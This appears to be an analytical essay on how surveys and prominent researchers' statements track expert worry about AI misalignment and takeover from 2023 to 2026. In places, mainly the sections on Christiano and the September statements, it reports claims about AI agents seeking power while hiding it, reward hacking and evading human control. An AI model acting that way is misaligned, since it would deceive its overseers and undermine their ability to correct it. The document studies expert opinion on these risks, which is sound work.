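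A bigger weakness of the open question for tracking concern about misalignment is that somebody has to interpret the answers. O'Donovan and colleagues define "misuse" as incorrect or inappropriate use, separately from malicious use, but their example of misuse is a worry about AI "in the wrong hands". Deliberate misuse could account for about 11% to 20% of answers, depending on which category such replies are put in. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, accepts that subjective judgement shaped the categories, and says that few respondents explained what kind of misuse they meant. If different people sorted the answers next time, the result could change even if researchers gave the same replies.

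### Do respondents know the concepts?

Many AI experts know little about the ideas behind questions on misalignment. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, most of them academics, on how well they knew several AI safety terms.

| Concept | Meaning | Had at most heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
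|---|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | making AI systems reliably pursue human values | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | supervising systems more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | the tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 63% | 21% |

Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in his detailed results 21% knew it well or fairly well and another 16% knew a little. People can also hold an idea without knowing its name. About half of respondents agreed that advanced AI will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts.

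Respondents who knew the concepts were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about alignment. Part of the correlation may also come from the sample. Most of its AI safety researchers came from the fellowship that funded the study, and these researchers knew the terms and were more worried.

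Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts to read, including an argument by Stuart Russell about alignment and a news article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to establish an effect. The result gives no sign that a quick explanation makes sceptics worried, though a short reading is a weak test of what years of study might do.

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents who had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment as everyone else, 5%. AI Impacts uses this to show that the result did not come from people who were already strongly worried about AI. But 5% could also be what many people write when they have no considered estimate, in which case the median could stay the same even if better-informed people changed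 their views.

A question about misalignment therefore needs the same plain definition in every survey. If a third of respondents barely know the term, many will base their answers on whatever description the survey gives. Familiarity can also grow between surveys. After a summer of news about agents disobeying their developers, more people might classify an ordinary software failure as misalignment, and the misalignment share could rise without anyone thinking AI was more dangerous.

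### A borrowed question at Harvard

An established question can get very different answers in a new setting. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) put AI Impacts' general question about extinction and severe disempowerment to the audience at a talk at Harvard University in March 2026. Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The mean was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers.

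The audience explains much of the gap. People had chosen to attend an event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where Soares was speaking. The survey also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, in the same words as two earlier polls. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The difference must therefore come from the people, the setting and the passage of time.

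Kestin and Soares also changed the question about extinction. They told people to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which makes the question conditional. Suppose someone puts the risk at 40% if nobody intervenes and 5% if governments do, and thinks there is a 30% chance that nobody will. Their answer to AI Impacts' question should be

0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 5% = 15.5%

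and their answer to the Harvard question should be 40%. The same person with the same beliefs would look more than twice as worried at Harvard.

The Harvard audience chose from seven ranges instead of writing a number. Four of the seven were above 40%, which may have made high answers seem more normal. The lowest was "under 5%", which the analysis counted as 2.5% even for someone who thought the risk was one in a million. The ranges also exaggerated the change in the median, which moved up one range after the talk, from a midpoint of 50% to 70%, while the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who took both surveys, 54 stayed in the same range.

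Nobody can say how much of the original gap is due to the audience, the added clause, the ranges or the years between the surveys, because all four changed together. The event offers a cleaner comparison, since the same people answered the same question twice in one evening. Their mean estimate rose by about 6 points, three times the rise in the mean answer to AI Impacts' general question between 2023 and 2024. Some of the 6 points may come from social pressure to agree with the speaker, but what people have just heard can still change their answers more than a year of news does.

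### A test for reported changes

A reported change in opinion is much more convincing if the earlier and later figures have four things in common:

- **Question:** the wording, definitions and assumptions are the same.
- **Population:** the same people answer, or researchers choose both samples in the same way and get similar people to reply.
- **Format:** people answer in the same form, such as a percentage, odds, a range or their own words.
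- **Horizon:** the forecasts cover the same length of time.

When a survey repeats a question about risk by a fixed date, each round covers a shorter period. Someone who sees a 4% chance of disaster each year should put the chance of disaster by the end of 2030 at about 18% if asked at the end of 2025, and 15% if asked a year later. They would appear to have become less worried, even though their estimate of the yearly risk hadn't changed.

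The question can also change when someone reports the result. In its first wave, LEAP asked experts what proportion of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid, and the average answer was 23%. According to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute first published this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected it. A forecaster who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would answer 23% but see no chance of a majority choosing it.

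Few of the comparisons in the debate pass all four checks.

| Comparison | Question | Population | Format | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' general question, 2023 and 2024 | same | same venues, fewer replies | same | same |
| Expert forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2100, XPT and LEAP | similar | different | different procedure | almost the same |
| Metaculus on AI as the cause of a catastrophe, 2024 and 2025 | same | open to anyone | same | almost the same |
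| Misalignment as the main worry in 2024 and the biggest risk in 2026 | different | different | different | different |

A change measured with different questions may still be real, but even similar questions can produce a misleading trend. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (AI Impacts, 2022) reports that the median AI researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% in both 2016 and 2022, while Zhang and colleagues got 2% from a similar question. Plotting the 2% between the two 5% results would show concern falling and then recovering, even though AI Impacts found no change.

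In 2023, AI Impacts tested a change of wording by adding work on bias to its examples of AI safety research for only some respondents. The two versions produced no significant difference in how highly people wanted society to prioritise this research, so AI Impacts combined the answers.

The list below ranks the effects of question design and audience alongside the disputed changes, from largest to smallest. Comparisons are between medians unless otherwise noted.

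| What differs | Size of the difference |
|---|---|
| Odds with examples instead of percentages, college graduates | almost a million times |
| New audience, added clause and answer ranges, Harvard | ten times |
| Deadline of 2100 instead of 2050, XPT | 2.4 to 2.9 times |
| **Experts' AI catastrophe forecast, XPT to LEAP** | **down by 58%** |
| Naming loss of control as the cause, AI Impacts 2023 | two times (mean up by 20%) |
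| **AI Impacts' general question, 2023 to 2024** | **two times (mean up by 13%)** |
| **"Extremely bad" outcomes, AI Impacts 2022 to 2023** | **mean down by 36%, median unchanged** |
| **Metaculus on AI as the cause, 2024 to 2025** | **down by 32%** |

The disputed changes (in bold) are all small enough that a different deadline could produce or hide them. The drop in experts' forecasts from the XPT to LEAP is about as large as the difference between their XPT forecasts for 2100 and 2050. The rise in answers to AI Impacts' general question is better evidence of a real change, despite the lower response rate in 2024, because AI Impacts kept the wording and format the same.

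## Did the reported swings come from a few prominent people?

Much of the rise in worry reported in September 2026 came from about half a dozen people, and few of them said they had changed their minds about misalignment. Those who described a change mostly said they now expected powerful AI sooner. The clearest case is Paul Christiano, who gave detailed numbers in both 2023 and 2026. Both times he put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers did little to prevent one, but by 2026 he thought it could happen within a year.

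### What they said in September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. In a thread on X, he wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he also wrote that executives choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. If so, he was revealing worries that his colleagues already had, and the thread gives little evidence about whether those worries had grown.

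Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?* reports that Coxon also said in the thread that "warning shots" such as the Hugging Face hack had made him more hopeful about deals between American labs, though he still didn't think the field was on course to prevent a global race.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. In a later post, reproduced in HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* (2026), he called the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves, which he said was happening faster than expected. He didn't say whether his estimate had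 changed.

On 9 September the BBC programme Newsnight interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI. NDTV Profit's *10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable* (2026) reports that the presenter asked whether he believed there was a "greater than 10% chance" of AI killing all humans within a decade. Hinton answered that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he added that nobody knew how to make a sensible one and that it would be very foolish to assume 1%. Hinton was accepting a figure from Hubinger's post, but readers who saw both headlines could easily have counted two independent estimates.

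Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation the same day, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). In a statement quoted in Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, he wrote that he "now" believed there was a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, citing the recent trajectory of AI capabilities and the "continued difficulty" of alignment. His wording suggests that capabilities had surprised him more than alignment had. Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI* adds that he expected humanity to lose control permanently if developers built superintelligence without more robust alignment.

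Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do and what motivates them, then released video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss, according to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*. Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of AI causing extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

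| Person | Date | Outcome | Estimate and horizon | Conditions | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | 8 September | everyone dies | "could" happen by the end of the decade | none stated | companies race to build self-improving systems |
| Hubinger | 8–9 September | everyone dies | over 10% within ten years | none stated | superintelligence arrives before alignment is solved |
| Hinton | 9 September | everyone dies | 10% within ten years is "not unreasonable" | none stated | AI that wants to harm people uses persuasion, viruses or cyberattacks |
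| Christiano | 9 September | permanent loss of control, in which most people could die | "meaningful risk" in the very near term | rapid progress without better alignment | training gives AI agents reasons to seek power and hide it |
| Irving | after Coxon's resignation | extinction | about 50%, no horizon reported | none reported | none reported |
| Nanda | after Coxon's resignation | extinction | at least 10%, no horizon reported | none reported | none reported |

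Hubinger and Christiano name alignment directly. Hinton describes misalignment without using the word when he says people must design AI so that it won't want to harm them. Coxon's complaint is partly structural, because it is about companies that can't slow down. None of the six gave a separate estimate for misuse, so the table has no misalignment share.

### The same names in 2023

These figures look less dramatic beside a list that Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, published three and a half years earlier. His March 2023 essay, carried by SSC Podcast (2023), included his own and several other people's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe.

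| Person | Estimate, March 2023 |
|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson | 2% |
| Will MacAskill | 3% |
| Paul Christiano | 10% to 20% |
| Scott Alexander | about 33% |
| Eli Lifland | 35% |
| Holden Karnofsky | 50%, on a related question |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | over 90% |

The middle figure is 33%. Of the four people who gave or accepted a number in September 2026, only Irving was clearly above that. A figure of 10% was already towards the low end of Alexander's list in 2023, though Punto Informatico says it now almost passes for moderate and takes this as a sign of how far the debate has moved.

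Alexander's list has no deadline and two of the later figures cover only ten years, so the comparison needs an adjustment. In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026), Alexander put the chance of AGI by 2034 at 50%. Someone who accepts that estimate and thinks AGI brings a 33% risk of catastrophe would put the risk by 2034 at no more than 0.5 × 33%, or about 17%. That is compatible with Hubinger's "more than 10%", so the two sets of estimates could describe much the same level of worry.

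The 2023 list also shows that the average estimate in an article can depend heavily on whom the journalist quotes. An article quoting Aaronson and MacAskill would have given an average of 2.5%, while one published the same day quoting Karnofsky and Yudkowsky would have given 70%.

### Christiano before and after

In 2023 Christiano published a breakdown of his views from which we can calculate a real misalignment share. He considered how humanity might irreversibly ruin its future within about ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

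| Route | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most people die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

If all the takeovers involve misaligned AI, Christiano's misalignment share was 22 ÷ 46, or about 48%. For outcomes in which most people die, he gave 11% to takeover and 9% to everything else, so the share was 55%. Both shares are close to the 50% that safety specialists gave in August 2020. Christiano warned that his numbers had about half a significant figure, and that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next. A later share of 35% or 65% would therefore be weak evidence that he had changed his mind.

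Newspapers could choose among several of his numbers, including 11%, 20%, 22% and 46%. That spring he told a podcast that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI takeover with many or most people dead. Futurism ran Al-Sibai's article under the headline *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, which uses only the top of that range.

Christiano returned to the subject in three public lectures in November 2026. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) put the chance of AI takeover at something like a coin flip if developers took the fastest and easiest path. He hoped the real probability was much lower because they would not take that path, but he still called the risk exceptionally high. In 2023 he had also given a 50% chance of takeover by systems that humans build if nobody made any effort to avoid it, and 15% assuming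 realistic efforts. A headline could easily omit the earlier 50% estimate and report a jump from 20% to 50%.

The two conditions differ. Christiano noted in 2023 that "no effort" was seriously ambiguous. Companies on the fastest path might still do some safety work. If so, the 2026 condition is milder, and the same 50% reflects more worry.

His forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive changed much more. In 2023 he gave very advanced AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Paul Christiano*. In a second interview on 16 November 2026, he said superintelligence had about a one in three chance of arriving within a year if development did not slow (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk of takeover during that year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed.

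Timing alone can produce most of that increase:

risk this year = P(powerful AI arrives this year) × P(takeover, if it arrives)

Spread evenly over seven years, the 15% chance of arrival given in 2023 is about 2% a year. Multiplying that by a 50% chance of takeover gives a yearly risk of 1%. With the 2026 arrival estimate, the same 50% gives 1/3 × 1/2, or about 17%. The yearly risk rises seventeenfold even though the chance of takeover, the factor that depends on alignment, stays the same. The calculation is rough because the definition of advanced AI may have differed between the two interviews, and the 15% would not really be spread evenly.

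Some of his other remarks suggest that his overall estimate has risen too. He told the lecture audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Heart disease and cancer each kill roughly a fifth of people in rich countries, so this implies a higher figure than the 11% he gave in 2023 for a takeover that kills most people. He also cited new evidence about alignment, including models that learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating. He thought the Hugging Face hack closely resembled a takeover attempt, except that the agents did not aim to take over or treat humans as obstacles.

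The blogger Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thought the picture Christiano gave was remarkably close to the one he might have given in 2016, except for the timing. In the LessWrong comments under Christiano's September statement, *personal statement on joining the openai board*, one reader found the tone stark compared with his earlier writing, while another thought he had softened it. Numerical estimates with the same conditions are a better guide than impressions of tone.

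### Who else changed?

Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026) also quotes Hinton as saying that his timeline had shortened from 30 to 50 years, to 10 to 20, and now to perhaps 10 or less. According to International Business Times, Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, has said that researchers expected AI to take decades or centuries, but that it might take only a few years. In March 2026, he warned Canada's House of Commons about models that people could use "against us" and models that could evade human control, which covers both misuse and loss of control.

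Yudkowsky's view has barely changed. Alexander listed him at over 90% in 2023, and his book with Nate Soares argues that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026), he had spent years trying to publicise the danger with little success. He was in the news again after Coxon's resignation, expressing the same opinion.

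The psychologist Steven Pinker has been just as consistent on the other side. Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* traces Pinker's scepticism about smarter AI to 2019, around the release of GPT-2. Pinker argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep growing, and that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander is Pinker's opponent in this debate and may not describe Pinker's earlier views as Pinker would, but neither man suggests that the events of 2026 changed them.

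| Person | What can be compared | What changed | Does it concern misalignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | probabilities and dates, 2023 and 2026 | mostly timing, perhaps overall risk | yes |
| Hinton | his own account of earlier dates | timing | yes, in substance |
| Bengio | his own account of earlier dates | timing | partly |
| Yudkowsky | near-certainty in 2023 and since | very little | yes |
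| Pinker | scepticism in 2019 and 2026 | very little | he doubts the premise |
| Coxon | disclosure of colleagues' private fears | unknown | partly |
| Hubinger | one estimate | self-improvement is faster than expected | yes |
| Irving and Nanda | one estimate each | unknown | not stated |

Joseph Carlsmith's upward revision is another genuine before-and-after pair, but it came before the reported swings began.

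Other sceptics responded to September's warnings without adopting them. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* reports that Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, disagreed with Coxon about timing and thought he was exaggerating, but found his account of the labs plausible and disconcerting. In Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026), security experts thought the known incidents called for tighter oversight rather than panic. The mathematician Klainerman, in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), called it irresponsible to predict that AGI will soon kill everyone. He thinks existing systems can improve parts of their own machinery but are nowhere near the self-sustaining acceleration that such predictions require. Because he disagrees about capabilities, evidence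 of misaligned behaviour would probably not change his mind.

### The quieter turn towards optimism

Fewer dated statements support the reported fall in worry between 2023 and 2025. One would expect this even if worry did fall, since a researcher who becomes slightly calmer has no reason to resign or post a warning.

Alex Turner comes closest to the reported pattern. He wrote his doctoral thesis on preventing AI from seeking power, and later came to think that technical alignment research was going better than expected. His reasons included years of disagreement with Yudkowsky's arguments, so obedient chatbots may not explain the change. In August 2026 he still put the probability of doom at 25%, according to Shapira's *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*. He resigned over DeepMind's contract with the Pentagon, which he said lacked binding restrictions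 on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He was objecting to what people might do with AI, though the title could suggest that he left because he feared extinction.

The essay *against if anyone builds it everyone dies*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives misaligned AI a 2.6% chance of killing or disempowering everyone, and puts the chance of AI being used to cause such an outcome in other ways at about 8%. If the two don't overlap, the misalignment share is 2.6 ÷ 10.6, or about 25%, half of Christiano's in 2023. But these are two people's views, so the difference between them doesn't show that the share fell.

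In 2023, people who had seen the same chatbots still disagreed about how hard alignment was. In a discussion of Christiano's numbers, one reader put the chance of disaster without effective intervention at 95% or more, because building powerful AI seemed easier than aligning it. Christiano answered that he had little sympathy for confidence in either direction. For example, he thought it was quite unclear whether models would learn to deceive their trainers, or whether models trained to answer easy questions honestly would also be honest about hard ones.

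### How selection can produce a swing

Suppose that over one year 50 of 1,000 researchers become more worried, 50 become less worried and 900 stay the same. Average opinion hasn't changed. But if newspapers quote 20 of the researchers who became more worried, 1 who became less worried and 4 who stayed the same, then 80% of the researchers quoted have become more worried. If the same newspapers had quoted only 2 newly worried researchers the year before, the number quoted would have risen tenfold. Reported worry can also fall without a change in average opinion, if editors commission articles about jobs and investment instead of extinction.

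September's coverage fits this pattern. Mint reported more than 125 million views for Coxon's thread, the Los Angeles Times more than 150 million and Klainerman more than 170 million. No survey has an audience close to that size. Of the six people in the table of September statements, only Christiano and Hinton said that their view of the danger had changed, and Hinton's change was about how soon it might arrive. Hubinger said that self-improvement was happening faster than expected, but not that his estimate had risen. Chivers (2026) accurately used "reaffirm" in the title *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, since people can reaffirm a warning without having changed their minds.

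Palisade's interviews also come from an unrepresentative sample, as Palisade acknowledges, according to SMARTmania. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and members of safety teams were over-represented. It had recorded 22 interviews and released 12. Nothing suggests that it held back the calmer ones, but even all 22 would be a poor guide to what staff at these companies think on average.

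None of this means that the people quoted are wrong or insincere. Selection affects what their statements can show about everyone else.

### What insiders might know

The prominent people may instead be the first to notice a real change in the evidence. Staff at the leading companies see unreleased models and internal measurements months before anyone else. General surveys could miss the change, especially since AI Impacts thinks such staff are probably under-represented in its sample. If they made up 2% of respondents and their average estimate doubled from 20% to 40%, the survey's overall mean would rise by only 0.4 percentage points, too little to detect.

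Some evidence suggests that concern inside AI companies extends well beyond a few prominent people. The Los Angeles Times describes an open letter from July 2026 in which employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind urged the US government to coordinate a global slowdown. By 28 July it had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI, and 267 people had signed anonymously. But people may have signed out of fear of misuse or an arms race rather than misalignment, and there is no earlier round of signatures to compare it with.

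According to International Business Times, Samuel Marks, one of Hubinger's colleagues, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. Senior people probably see more of the evidence, but they may also have been worried to begin with, since disagreement about these dangers was one reason Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, however, the longest-serving researchers were less pessimistic than average.

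Insiders know most about how fast the models are improving, and they report being most surprised by that speed. They may know no more than anyone else about how a catastrophe would unfold. Talking Points Memo, drawing on Marcus, argues that most people who fear extinction have little expertise in the fields where they imagine it starting, such as biology. Private evidence could therefore justify much earlier forecast dates without doing much to settle whether AI could kill everyone.

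Some of the evidence was also public, so an outsider's sudden alarm may sometimes be a late response to old information. When many forecasters moved their dates earlier after a METR report in autumn 2026, Zvi complained in *Quickly, There's No Time* that they should have done so months before, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace in public. He also worried that some were now overreacting.

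Lab employees also have interests that may affect what they say about risk. Mary Phuong of DeepMind told Palisade that viewers should distrust her because a lab pays her. Some critics suspect that large companies emphasise danger to attract regulation that would keep out smaller competitors. Coxon, by contrast, describes companies that publicly understate their fears. Either incentive could change what employees say without changing what they believe. An anonymous survey of lab staff, repeated every few months with separate questions about misalignment and misuse, would be much harder to distort than resignations and interviews.
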